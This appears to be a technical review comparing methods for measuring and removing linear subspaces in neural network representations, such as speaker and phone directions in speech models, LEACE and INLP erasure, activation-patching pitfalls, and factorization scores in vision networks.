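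Suppose four phones have centroids at (10, 0.1), (10, −0.1), (−10, 0.1) and (−10, −0.1), and speakers differ only along the second axis, by 0.02 in either direction. With noise of 0.02, a linear classifier identifies the phones with nearly 100% accuracy. Collapsing the speaker direction removes 0.01% of the phone variance, so Ph\Spk is 0.9999. But it also merges the phones in pairs, which reduces accuracy to 50%.

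A low value can be equally misleading. Let a frame be (10p + s, p), which encodes the phone once on a large scale and once on a small one. Collapsing the speaker direction, (1, 0), removes 99% of the phone variance, so CRV is 0.01. The second coordinate still encodes the phone, and a classifier can read it without error when the noise is 0.1. Naowarat and colleagues found evidence of such redundancy in BERT, where different estimators returned distinct subspaces that each preserved the information about gender. They describe CRV as conceptually similar to their own measure of interference, which uses a classifier's errors instead of variance. In the two examples above, using classifier errors would lead to the opposite conclusion.

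### Neither variance nor readability shows use

Information can also be readable from directions that the rest of the network does not use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a minimal example. A network takes a number x, computes the hidden vector (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second entry plus the third, which equals x. The first entry carries half the variance, and a probe reads x from it perfectly, but changing it has no effect on the output.

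Researchers often use activation patching to find out what a network uses. They run the network on one input and replace part of its internal activity with activity recorded from another input. Makelov and colleagues showed that this can mislead when the replaced part is a single direction. Suppose a network turns an input x into the hidden vector (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second entry plus the third, which equals x. For x = 1, the hidden vector is (1, 0, 1). Patching it along the direction halfway between the first two axes, with values recorded for x = 5, gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if that direction carried x. But the difference between the inputs came from the first entry, which the output ignores, and the patch moved it into the second entry, which is always 0 in normal operation.

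They found a similar effect in the language model GPT-2 Small, in a task where the model must work out which of two people receives an object. They used an optimisation method called distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction in one layer. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that the next weight matrix maps to zero, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching the whole layer slightly increased the preference for the correct name.

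In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion". They applied the same test to the third entry of the small network, which does carry x to the output, and it failed too. After they removed the part that the output weights ignore, patching from 1 to 5 gave 1.8. They also considered the GPT-2 evidence weak, since the patch changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a partial shift is meaningful where several components share a task. They had also conceded that the roles in their small network are somewhat artificial, because rotating its hidden layer exchanges them.

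Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) later examined how often patching takes a network outside its normal operation. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, they found that several common methods produce activity that does not occur naturally. This is harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part, but not if it activates a pathway that is normally inactive. They stress that which of these cases matters depends on the claim a researcher wants to make.

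Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this danger by planting silent pathways in four language models. On a task about gendered pronouns, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on the planted pathways when these drove individual units outside their normal range. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of the successes of standard interventions showed such dependence. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on a grammar task looked suspicious after DAS had been barred from the main directions. However, the check for this dependence caught at most 2.6% of cases when the planted pathways kept every unit within its normal range, so the low figures for unmodified models do not rule out pathways of that kind.

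CRV takes its directions from centroids rather than searching for directions that change the output, which makes them less prone to this problem. But CRV involves no intervention, so it can't show whether a speech model uses its speaker subspace. Testing that would require altering frame representations while keeping them close to values that occur naturally.

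## Does removing a subspace remove the information?

Removing the speaker subspace makes speakers much harder to identify but rarely hides them completely. It also works less well for speakers whose recordings weren't used to define the subspace. CRV can't show how much speaker information remains, because Ph\Spk measures only how much phone variance is lost. Measuring the variance of the speaker centroids wouldn't help either, because collapsing every speaker direction reduces it to zero even if individual frames still contain speaker information. Detecting that information requires classifiers trained after the removal.

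### Collapsing all the speaker directions

Liu and colleagues collapsed all 40 speaker directions of CPC-big in the same recordings used to find those directions. They then trained new linear probes on half of each speaker's utterances and tested them on the other half. Speaker error rose from 0.45% to 82.30%, while phone error rose only from 25.18% to 25.37%. The speaker probe was still right for 17.7% of frames, about seven times the 2.5% expected from guessing among 40 speakers.

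A probe can give an unhelpful direction no weight, so removing that direction makes little difference to its accuracy. The ABX test has no training step and compares the vectors as they are. It checks whether a recording lies closer to another recording of the same sound sequence than to one of a different sequence. In the across-speaker version, a difference in voice can push apart two recordings of the same sequence.

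In CPC-big, collapsing the speaker directions lowered the across-speaker error from 4.11% to 3.77% and the within-speaker error from 3.38% to 3.24%. The across-speaker error fell further in CPC-small, from 8.10% to 6.73%. But a change of speaker still made the task harder. In CPC-big, the gap between the two error rates only shrank from 0.73 to 0.53 percentage points.

A simpler treatment is centring, which subtracts each speaker's mean vector from all of that speaker's frames. Like collapsing, this makes the speaker centroids coincide, but it keeps the variation within each person's speech along the speaker directions, which collapsing removes. The table compares the two for CPC-big, with error rates in percent. Its last two rows give treatments that can be applied to unfamiliar speakers. Liu and colleagues did not report phone error for these treatments.

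| Treatment | Speaker error | Phone error | ABX, same speaker | ABX, across speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 25.18 | 3.38 | 4.11 |
| Subtract each speaker's mean | 76.07 | 25.19 | 3.39 | 3.97 |
| Collapse 40 directions from the same speakers | 82.30 | 25.37 | 3.24 | 3.77 |
| Subtract each utterance's mean | 69.04 | – | 3.44 | 4.03 |
| Collapse 57 directions from 251 other speakers | 65.52 | – | 3.14 | 3.80 |

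Liu and colleagues also tried rescaling each dimension after centring. This raised speaker error to 82.99%, slightly higher than collapsing did, but made ABX slightly worse. Hiding the speaker better therefore doesn't always make phones easier to tell apart.

### Directions learned from other people

A practical speaker-removal method has to work on new voices, so Liu and colleagues computed speaker directions from 251 other LibriSpeech speakers, with 25 minutes of speech each, and collapsed those directions in the recordings of the original 40. The probe still identified the speaker correctly in about 34% of frames (65.52% error), compared with 18% when the directions came from the 40 speakers themselves.

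Removing more directions did not solve the problem, because after about 50, speaker error rose only slowly and ABX error began to increase. Liu and colleagues interpreted this as overfitting, with the weaker directions describing the particular people in the sample rather than speakers in general. They chose the number of directions that gave the lowest across-speaker ABX error on the 40 speakers, which was 57 for CPC-big, so the ABX scores in the last row of the table slightly understate the error. On another 40 speakers not used for this choice, across-speaker error still fell from 4.22% to 4.01%.

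Centring each utterance hid the speaker slightly better than collapsing these borrowed directions in all three models. Collapsing gave better ABX scores in the two CPC models, but centring did better in APC. Collapsing can also run while someone is still speaking, whereas centring needs the mean of the whole utterance.

A different linear method leaves a similar remainder. *Eta-WavLM* (Ruggiero, Testa and colleagues, 2025) starts from a speaker embedding, a single vector that a separate speaker-recognition network computes for each utterance. It fits a linear map from these embeddings to WavLM's frame representations, then subtracts the prediction from every frame. This shifts all frames of an utterance by the same vector, so the method resembles centring with a predicted mean.

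A classifier's accuracy at identifying ten LibriSpeech speakers fell from 82.30% to 55.73%. Guessing would give about 10%, so much of the speaker information is still there. Ruggiero and colleagues nevertheless call the result speaker-independent and support this with a two-dimensional plot in which the speakers no longer form clusters.

### Why one projection may not be enough

Researchers working on text met the same problem when they tried to remove gender from word vectors. A natural method is to train a linear classifier for gender and collapse the directions it uses. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Null It Out* that a new classifier can often still do better than guessing afterwards, because several directions partly reflect the same label. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a classifier, collapses its directions, and repeats this on what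 is left until no classifier succeeds.

Thirty-five rounds of INLP on vectors for words with a strong male or female bias reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting that bias from 100% to 49.3%. INLP found directions that people had missed. Removing ten of its directions reduced accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten directions chosen by hand from pairs such as "he" and "she" left it at 80.7%.

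A small example shows why INLP can also remove too much. Suppose that s is +1 for one speaker and −1 for the other, and that n stands for everything else in the frame, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let each frame be

z = (s + n, n)

The first number minus the second gives s exactly, so a good classifier relies on the direction (1, −1). Collapsing that direction replaces both numbers with their average, s/2 + n. If n follows a normal distribution, a second classifier can still identify the speaker 69% of the time. INLP then has to collapse the remaining direction too, which removes n along with the information about the speaker.

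A better direction to collapse is the one through the centroids, which lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Collapsing (1, 0) leaves (0, n). This contains no information about the speaker and preserves n, which could include the phone.

### The LEACE guarantee

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that if all classes have the same mean vector, no linear predictor of the class can achieve a lower loss than the best constant guess. They also proved the converse, that some linear predictor beats the best constant guess whenever the class means differ. The theorem applies to every convex loss, including the cross-entropy loss commonly used to train linear probes.

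The first half of the proof uses the fact that a linear predictor's output for the average frame of a class is the average of its outputs for that class. If the loss is convex, the loss at that average output is at most the average loss over the class, so replacing every frame with its class mean cannot increase the loss. If the class means are all equal, this replaces every frame with the same vector, and the predictor gives a constant output whose loss is no higher than before.

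Many projections make the class means equal. Collapsing every centroid direction is one of them, so Liu and colleagues' procedure has the same guarantee. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) selects the projection that changes the frames least on average. It has three steps:

1. Whiten the data, which means transforming it linearly so that it has the same variance in every direction and no correlations.
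2. Collapse the directions in which the whitened class means differ.
3. Undo the whitening.

In the example, LEACE turns (s + n, n) into (n, n). The mean squared change is 1, because LEACE removes only s. Ordinary collapsing of the direction (1, 0) gives (0, n), a mean squared change of 2. LEACE changes the vector less because it uses the second number to calculate how much of the first is due to the speaker.

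LEACE also removes far fewer dimensions than INLP. Belrose and colleagues used both methods to erase 18 part-of-speech categories, such as noun and verb, from BERT. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP had removed 360 after 20 rounds and a classifier could still predict the categories better than by guessing.

Two projections can both prevent linear probes from recovering a concept, yet differ in how much they disrupt the network. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B and measured its prediction loss in bits per byte of text. The loss was 0.69 before erasure and stayed there when they removed random subspaces of the same size. It rose to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with an older method that equalizes the class means by orthogonal projection. A new linear probe can adapt to distortions in the rest of the vector, but the network's later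 layers have fixed weights and cannot. Someone using only the older method would therefore have concluded that the model relies on part of speech much more than the LEACE result suggests.

### Why the guarantee stops at the fitting data

The class means in the theorem are averages over the data used to compute the projection. Other frames from the same classes have slightly different averages, so the projection leaves small gaps between their means. A probe trained on those frames can combine many such gaps across hundreds of dimensions. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fully trained linear probe must output a constant on the data used to fit LEACE, so a score at chance there is no evidence of how a probe would score on new data.

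Liu and colleagues' result for the original 40 speakers is harder to explain. Collapsing all the speaker directions made the centroids coincide over the whole dataset, yet the probe was still right 17.7% of the time. The centroids could still differ within the half of the utterances used to train the probe. But if both halves contributed to the centroids, a speaker's average that is displaced in one direction in the training half must be displaced in the opposite direction in the test half, so a probe that relied only on these displacements would do worse than guessing on the test half.

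One possible explanation is that the theorem concerns loss, whereas the probe is scored on accuracy. Suppose that 90% of speaker A's frames lie at −1 and the rest at 9, while 90% of speaker B's lie at 1 and the rest at −9. Both means are 0, so a constant guess has the lowest convex loss. Yet the rule "below zero means A" is right 90% of the time. A probe trained on half of the data could find such a rule by accident, because the means in that half are not exactly equal. The discrepancy could also arise if the centroids were computed from different frames than those given to the probe. Liu and colleagues do not discuss it.

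The theorem also does not cover nonlinear classifiers. After INLP had reduced the linear classifier's accuracy to 49.3%, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small neural network that correctly identified the gender bias of 85.0% of the words.

Information can also remain within subgroups. Ravfogel et al. note that gender may be unpredictable over a whole set of biographies but still predictable among nurses alone. He et al. found the same effect in four image models. After LEACE had erased an attribute, linear traces of it remained among pictures that shared another label. They also prove that if two yes-or-no labels are associated, erasing the first both overall and within each value of the second removes all linear information about the second.

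Because phones and speakers are almost independent in read speech, that proof has little bearing on them. But an interaction between the two can have the same effect even when they are not associated. In the entangled example from the previous section, each frame was (0.1s, 0.1p, s·p). Collapsing the speaker direction leaves (0, 0.1p, s·p). The average no longer depends on the speaker, but anyone who knows the phone p can still work out s from the third number.

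### Four measures for one subspace

Naowarat and colleagues separate the question of removal into four measurements. For a speaker subspace, with phones as the other concept, they are:

- retention, the accuracy of a speaker probe inside the subspace;
- leakage, the accuracy of a speaker probe on what is left after removing the subspace;
- purity, the error of a phone probe inside the subspace;
- interference, the error of a phone probe after removing the subspace.

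High retention and low leakage mean that the subspace contains the concept. High purity and low interference mean that the subspace is disentangled from the other concept. The limits for each measure are the probe's score on the complete vector and the score from always choosing the most common class. Liu and colleagues had measured leakage for speakers and interference with phones, but not retention or purity.

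Naowarat and colleagues also estimate the subspace on one dataset, train the probe on a second and test it on a third. Earlier erasure studies often estimated the subspace and trained the probe on the same data, which is the case where the LEACE guarantee applies.

They compare five ways of estimating a subspace, along with a random baseline:

- Multinomial logistic regression trains a linear classifier and takes the span of its weight vectors.
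- Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds the directions in which class means differ most relative to the spread within classes.
- Centroid PCA is Liu and colleagues' method.
- The covariance method takes the directions in which the vectors covary with the class labels.
- LEACE takes the part of each frame that it would subtract in order to erase the concept.
- Random projection draws as many random vectors as there are classes.

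### Two subspaces for gender in BERT

Naowarat and colleagues first tested the measures on short biographies, each labelled with one of 28 professions and one of two genders. BERT turned each biography into one vector. A probe on the complete vectors identified gender with 99.1% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for always choosing the more common gender.

Logistic regression and LEACE each found a gender subspace with 99.3% retention. A new probe still identified gender 98.7% of the time after removal of the logistic regression subspace, compared with 58.6% after removal of the LEACE subspace. BERT therefore encodes gender redundantly, and a probe can read it from more than one subspace. Naowarat and colleagues warn that many studies describe a concept's geometry using a subspace chosen only for high retention, and that those studies' conclusions may not hold for another subspace with equal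 retention.

Whether gender and profession appear disentangled depends on which subspace one removes. Removing LEACE's gender direction raised the profession error only from 25.3% to 26.5%, but removing its profession subspace raised the gender error from 0.9% to 15.1%. A single gender direction can hold only a little information about 28 professions, while the many profession directions can easily overlap with gender. With logistic regression, removing the profession subspace left the gender error at 0.8%, but it also left much of the profession information in place.

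Leakage grew after fine-tuning, the further training of a model for a specific task. In versions of BERT fine-tuned to classify professions, a probe still identified gender 68.5% of the time after LEACE, even though fine-tuning had made gender slightly harder to read from the complete vectors.

### Phones and speakers in HuBERT

For speech, Naowarat and colleagues used layer 11 of HuBERT. They estimated the subspaces from five hours of speech by 40 people, then trained and tested the probes on speech by 40 other people. The phone categories were the same in both groups. The first table gives the results for the phone subspace in percent, with the best possible value of each measure in the last row.

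| Phone subspace from | Retention | Leakage | Speaker error inside | Speaker error after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 57.9 | 87.6 | 92.5 | 22.5 |
| Logistic regression | 87.0 | 85.6 | 93.1 | 22.6 |
| LDA | 82.5 | 86.0 | 94.6 | 22.0 |
| Centroid PCA | 76.6 | 29.6 | 94.6 | 21.1 |
| Covariance | 76.6 | 29.6 | 94.8 | 21.1 |
| LEACE | 82.6 | 29.6 | 94.3 | 21.2 |
| Best possible | 87.8 | 7.8 | 97.3 | 20.1 |

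The second table gives the same measures for the speaker subspace.

| Speaker subspace from | Retention | Leakage | Phone error inside | Phone error after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 7.5 | 77.4 | 42.3 | 12.4 |
| Logistic regression | 47.3 | 63.0 | 73.8 | 12.4 |
| LDA | 48.8 | 63.6 | 88.3 | 12.4 |
| Centroid PCA | 18.1 | 54.3 | 38.7 | 12.5 |
| Covariance | 18.0 | 54.4 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
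| LEACE | 48.9 | 54.4 | 88.3 | 12.5 |
| Best possible | 79.9 | 2.7 | 92.2 | 12.2 |

Phone information is better contained than speaker information. LEACE keeps most of the phone information inside its subspace. Phone accuracy outside the subspace is 29.6%, still well above the 7.8% from always choosing the most common phone. For speakers, accuracy is 48.9% inside the subspace, out of a possible 79.9%, and 54.4% outside it.

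Removing speaker directions without harming phone classification is weak evidence for a separate speaker subspace, because removing random directions can be just as harmless. In the last column of the speaker table, the phone error is 12.5% after collapsing the centroid PCA directions and 12.4% after collapsing random ones. HuBERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, and a phone probe can easily do without 40 of them. The same caution applies to the unchanged phone error that Liu and colleagues reported for CPC-big, since they did not test random directions. Their lower ABX error is better evidence because it shows an improvement.

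Random removal is a useful comparison for leakage. Removing 40 random dimensions leaves speaker accuracy at 77.4%, so the drop to 54.3% with centroid PCA is due to the choice of directions and not just the loss of 40 dimensions.

Centroid PCA does less well on purity. A phone probe confined to centroid PCA's speaker subspace is wrong only 38.7% of the time, slightly less often than one confined to a random subspace. By this measure, the speaker subspace contains at least as much phone information as random directions do, even though the speaker and phone centroids are nearly orthogonal. Both results can hold because phones differ much more than speakers do, so even a small share of the phone variance along the speaker directions can be enough to tell phones apart.

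In both tables, LEACE matches LDA on retention and purity, and the covariance method on leakage and interference, to within a few tenths of a point. The frame (s + n, n) shows why this follows from the algebra. The first number minus the second gives the speaker exactly, and both LDA and LEACE read the speaker from this difference. LDA then removes the direction (1, −1), which leaves a difference between the speaker means. LEACE and the covariance method instead remove (1, 0), the direction in which the means differ.

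Centroid PCA also removes (1, 0), but it uses only the first number to identify the speaker. That number is s + n, so it includes the phone information in n and identifies the speaker only 84% of the time. In HuBERT, the centroid PCA and LEACE speaker subspaces are nearly identical, so the difference between their phone errors (38.7% for centroid PCA and 88.3% for LEACE) comes from how each method projects frames into the subspace. Low purity under centroid PCA does not mean that speaker and phone information cannot be separated.

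### Speakers outside the fitting data

The speaker subspace could leak because HuBERT has no compact speaker subspace, or because 40 people are too few to find one. To check, Naowarat and colleagues estimated the LEACE subspace from the same recordings they used to train the probe. Leakage fell from 54.4% to 2.7%, the same as always guessing the most common speaker, and retention rose to 75.6%. So 40 dimensions are enough to remove speaker information for 40 known people, and the difficulty is finding directions that also work for other people.

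The centroids of 40 speakers differ along at most 39 directions. A new speaker's voice can differ from theirs along other directions, and removing a subspace fitted to the first group doesn't remove those. Phones have an advantage here because their categories stay the same across groups of speakers.

Naowarat and colleagues then estimated the subspace from 1,172 people and varied its size. The table shows results for the same 40 test speakers, none of whom were among the 1,172. A probe on the complete vectors identifies the speaker 80.0% of the time and makes a phone error 12.2% of the time.

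| People used for fitting | Dimensions removed | Retention | Leakage | Phone error inside | Phone error after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 48.9 | 54.4 | 88.3 | 12.5 |
| 1,172 | 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 89.0 | 12.4 |
| 1,172 | 100 | 70.2 | 23.8 | 83.9 | 12.6 |
| 1,172 | 300 | 75.6 | 11.3 | 60.5 | 14.0 |
| 1,172 | 500 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 30.2 | 17.1 |
| 1,172 | 700 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 36.6 |

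With the subspace fixed at 40 dimensions, using almost 30 times as many people lowered leakage only to 39.7%. Most of the further improvement came from removing more dimensions. With 100 removed, a probe identified the speaker less than a quarter of the time, and phone error had hardly changed. This works well for someone who wants to hide most of the speaker information and keep the phone information.

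The larger subspaces are harder to call speaker subspaces because they also contain phone information. At 500 dimensions, leakage falls to 6.9%, but a phone probe inside the subspace is about 70% accurate. Some of that accuracy is due to size alone, since a phone probe reaches 57.7% on even 40 random dimensions. A fair test would compare each subspace with a random one of the same size, but Naowarat and colleagues report results for random subspaces only at the smallest size.

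Removing 700 dimensions leaves 68. Leakage is 3.7%, still slightly above the 2.7% from always guessing the most common speaker, while phone error has tripled to 36.6%. Naowarat and colleagues conclude that linear speaker information cannot be removed completely without harming phone recognition. This result applies to LEACE at one layer of HuBERT, but using another layer would probably not avoid the problem. In fits using 40 people, the earlier layers retained more speaker information inside the subspace but also leaked more, and no layer combined high retention with low leakage.

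## Which other projection measures exist, and when do they disagree?

Besides CRV, researchers measure overlap between two kinds of information with principal angles, the share of one dataset's variance that lies inside the other's subspace, and a factorization score developed for vision. These measures weight directions differently, so they can rank the same pairs of datasets in opposite orders. A newer method learns how to split a representation into blocks, then tests the split by deleting one block at a time.

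### Principal angles

Principal angles compare two subspaces without using any data. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on until the smaller subspace has no directions left. To compute the angles, one describes each subspace by a matrix, U or V, whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. The cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of

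UᵀV

For the speaker and phone directions, UᵀV is Liu and colleagues' matrix of cosines, except that it keeps the signs. Its singular values measure the overlap between the two subspaces, which can be large even when every entry in the matrix is small. In the earlier example, the speaker direction has a cosine of only 0.26 to each of 14 phone directions, but it is 13 degrees from the phone subspace.

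Principal angles don't depend on how much variance lies along each axis. In the worked examples, X has 60%, 30% and 10% of its variance on three axes. If Y has 20% of its variance on the first of these axes and the rest on two axes where X has none, the angles are 0, 90 and 90 degrees. They would be the same if the shared axis held 0.1% or 99% of Y's variance. If Y instead varies along the same three axes as X, with the variances in reverse order, all three angles are 0. The CRVs for these two pairs are 0.80 and 0.72, so the pairs are much more alike by CRV than by principal angles.

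This makes principal angles suitable for directions without variances, such as the weights of two probes. Park and colleagues used the mean angle to measure the separation between two probe subspaces. They found that, across eight benchmarks, this separation correlates strongly with the gap between what a language model encodes and what it answers. However, the mean can be far from every individual angle. For the pair with one shared axis, it is 60 degrees, although no angle is close to 60. For centroids, another drawback is that the weakest principal directions, which are often mostly noise, count as much as the strongest.

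### Three readings of one curve

The share of Y's variance inside X's whole subspace is

tr(P C) / tr(C)

where C is the covariance of Y, P projects onto X's subspace, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. This share is 1 minus the final height of the CRV curve. It ignores how X's variance is distributed over its directions, and therefore their order. It shows how much of Y's variance would disappear if someone removed everything along which X varies. The alignment index used in neuroscience is similar but keeps a fixed number of directions.

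Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, proposed a score for how separately a visual system represents variables such as an object's pose and the lighting:

factorization = 1 − (variance the variable causes inside the subspace of the others) / (all the variance it causes)

The other variables' subspace is spanned by the leading principal directions that together hold 90% of the variance those variables cause. The score is the height of the CRV curve at 0.9 on the horizontal axis, whereas CRV is the curve's average height over the whole axis. For the pair with reversed variances, X's first two directions hold exactly 90% of its variance and 40% of Y's, so the score is 0.6. With a cutoff of 91%, the third direction would also be included and the score would fall to 0.

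Lindsey and Issa also define a version without a cutoff, based on the covariance matrices A and B of the two datasets:

factorization = 1 − tr(AB) / √(tr(A²) tr(B²))

This version uses the same squared cosines as CRV but weights each by the product of the two directions' shares of variance. It does not depend on the order of the directions or of the datasets. It is 0 whenever the two covariance matrices are proportional, whereas CRV has no such fixed minimum.

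The table gives the value of every measure for the earlier examples. "Y in X" means that X supplies the directions and Y is the dataset measured. Swapping X and Y does not change the values in the last two columns.

| Measure | One shared axis, Y in X | One shared axis, X in Y | Reversed variances | Identical datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal angles | 0°, 90°, 90° | 0°, 90°, 90° | 0°, 0°, 0° | 0°, 0°, 0° |
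| Share of variance inside | 20% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Factorization, 90% cutoff | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Factorization, covariance | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0 |
| CRV | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.27 |

CRV and the factorization score with the 90% cutoff disagree most in the first two columns. CRV rises from 0.80 for Y in X to 0.88 for X in Y, while the factorization score falls from 0.80 to 0.40. The shared axis is Y's weakest, so CRV collapses it last and gives it a weight of only 0.2. Y's two stronger axes hold only 80% of its variance, so the 90% cutoff also includes the shared axis, and the factorization score counts it in full. CRV therefore better reflects the effect of removing a few leading directions, while the factorization score better reflects the effect of removing nearly all of them.

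All of these measures need a chance baseline. If one dataset has a random orientation, the expected value of the covariance version is 1 − √(k₁k₂)/d, where k₁ and k₂ are the participation ratios of the two datasets and d is the number of dimensions. For 39 speaker directions and 38 phone directions with evenly spread variance in 768 dimensions, this baseline is 0.95.

### Factorization in visual cortex and vision networks

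Lindsey and Issa asked how a visual system can recognise an object while keeping track of its pose and surroundings. The system could discard information about pose and surroundings, a strategy they call invariance, or keep it in directions orthogonal to those for identity. They measure invariance to a variable as 1 minus the ratio of the variance that variable causes to the variance all variables cause together.

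The first analysis used existing recordings from macaques viewing objects in varied poses on varied backgrounds. The recordings came from 128 sites in V4, a middle stage of visual processing, and 128 in inferior temporal cortex (IT), a later stage important for recognising objects. In both areas, factorization of identity was higher than with shuffled object labels. Factorization and invariance both increased from V4 to IT.

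To test whether factorization helps recognition, they rotated the average responses to the objects so that the main directions of variation between objects lined up with those within objects. Each response kept its deviation from its object's average. Invariance stayed the same, but factorization fell and a decoder identified the objects much less accurately. This alignment is close to the worst case, so the result shows that overlap can harm recognition, but not that the brain's arrangement does better than a random orientation would.

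For artificial networks, they could generate as many images as they needed. They took 100 scenes and made ten versions of each scene for each of four variables: background, lighting, object pose and camera viewpoint. They fed the resulting 4,000 images to networks with a range of architectures and training objectives. The trained networks factorized all four variables more than an untrained ResNet-50, a standard image network. Training usually increased invariance to background and lighting but reduced invariance to pose and viewpoint.

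Lindsey and Issa then compared the networks with 12 sets of neural and behavioural data from macaques and humans. For each of the four variables, networks with higher factorization generally predicted the data better. Networks that were more invariant to background and lighting also predicted the data better, but those more invariant to pose and viewpoint did not. The pattern held for both versions of the score, for other cutoffs, and when they estimated pose and viewpoint factorization from natural films.

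An eLife reviewer of the first version of Lindsey and Issa's article suspected that the correlation between factorization and similarity to the brain reflected the number of dimensions a network uses. In the published article, adding factorization to classification accuracy improved the prediction of which networks match the brain, but adding dimensionality did not improve it for the neural and fMRI data.

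Another reviewer objected that the test of brain similarity fits a linear map from network to neurons, which can undo any skew between subspaces. This is only partly right, because the fits penalised large weights and used the 300 leading principal components, and both of these depend on lengths. Lindsey and Issa also report similar results with a comparison based on similarities between images, which requires no fitted map. The same reviewer criticised the first draft's choice of ten principal components as arbitrary. The published paper uses the 90% rule and includes the covariance version of the measure, which doesn't require choosing a number of components.

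The editors call the evidence for the correlation "convincing" in their assessment printed with Lindsey and Issa's article. The comparison across networks can't show that factorization causes the better match, and Lindsey and Issa propose testing this by training networks to factorize.

Another reviewer asked whether a high score guarantees that a change of pose moves the response in the same direction for every object. It does not, and the entangled frames (0.1s, 0.1p, s·p) from the earlier section are a counterexample. For either speaker, changing the phone moves the frame only along the second and third axes, while the speaker averages differ only along the first, so phone factorization is 1. But the direction of the phone change depends on the speaker, and with noise a single linear classifier for both speakers identified the phone only about 58% of the time. CRV also fails to detect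 this dependence.

### Splitting a network into blocks

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, define separation by what happens when part of the representation is missing. They multiply a representation h by a matrix Q and divide the result into three blocks, one for each of two functions and one for everything else. They learn Q under one of three constraints:

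- A permutation only reorders the units, so each block is a set of whole units.
- An orthogonal matrix rotates the space, so the blocks correspond to subspaces at right angles.
- A general invertible matrix can also stretch and skew the space, so the subspaces can meet at other angles.

Every permutation is an orthogonal matrix, and every orthogonal matrix is invertible, so each constraint is looser than the one before.

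To test a split, Saha and colleagues run a recurrent network and, at every step, apply Q to its activity, set one block to zero, and transform back with the inverse of Q. A split passes if deleting each block impairs its own function but not the other block's, a pattern neuropsychologists call a double dissociation. Their index is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended ones, or 0 if the result is negative.

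In one task, the network receives noisy motion and colour signals, and a cue determines which one it must report. The table shows average accuracies, in percent, over ten networks with an invertible Q.

| Block deleted | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| Motion | 50.8 | 83.6 |
| Colour | 84.6 | 55.8 |
| Everything else | 72.4 | 72.0 |

The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the unintended drops are 3.6 points for colour and 2.6 for motion, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. Without the motion block, the network's answers about motion are close to guesses between two options. The third block also matters, but about equally for both functions.

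Saha and colleagues also trained networks on 11 tasks and compared two tasks that need different computations: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. They did this with two activation functions, softplus and tanh. In image networks, they separated a picture's content from its artistic style, using photographs redrawn in the style of paintings. Here they found each picture's 99 nearest neighbours within a block instead of deleting blocks. The style ratio is the proportion of neighbours sharing the picture's style in the style block, divided by the proportion sharing it in the content block. The content ratio is the equivalent for content, and a ratio of 1 means no separation.

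| Network and functions | Score | Whole units | Rotation | Invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, softplus, two tasks | Index | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Recurrent, tanh, two tasks | Index | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Recurrent, tanh, motion and colour | Index | near 0 | near 0 | 0.28 |
| Swin-Base, images | Style ratio | 1.1 | 7.2 | 16.1 |
| Swin-Base, images | Content ratio | 1.0 | 2.6 | 5.3 |

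In the softplus network, 74% of units specialise in one of the two tasks, so sorting whole units by task separates the two without a rotation. In the tanh network only 30% of units specialise, and the separation appears only after a rotation. The invertible map's slightly lower score on the softplus network must come from imperfect training of the split, since the map could also have learned the best rotation.

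The method fails in some networks. The ResNet image models show hardly any separation. For ResNet-50, both ratios are about 1.2 even with an invertible map. In the language model Pythia 410M, a rotation and an invertible map both separate syntax from meaning, but the invertible map scores higher on only four of the six measures.

### What non-orthogonal bases change

Deleting a block with an invertible Q is an oblique projection, like LEACE. It can remove one function's subspace and leave the other's untouched even when the two are not at right angles. This matters in the motion and colour task, where rotations failed at every block size tested, from 2 to 50 dimensions.

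Showing only that two subspaces are orthogonal after an invertible map Q means little, because such a map exists for any two subspaces that share no direction. Saha and colleagues therefore limit Q's condition number, the ratio of its greatest to its least stretching. Making two directions at an angle θ perpendicular requires a condition number of at least 1/tan(θ/2), which is 2.4 for 45 degrees. Some of their maps for image networks reached about 10,000, enough to make directions only about 0.01 degrees apart perpendicular.

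The evidence for separate functions must come from the deletions and their controls. Flexibility alone evidently does not produce a double dissociation. In the motion and colour networks, random maps with the same amounts of stretching gave an average index of 0.0009, and maps learned from shuffled targets gave 0.010. For pairs of tasks that share most of their computation, the index never exceeded 0.052.

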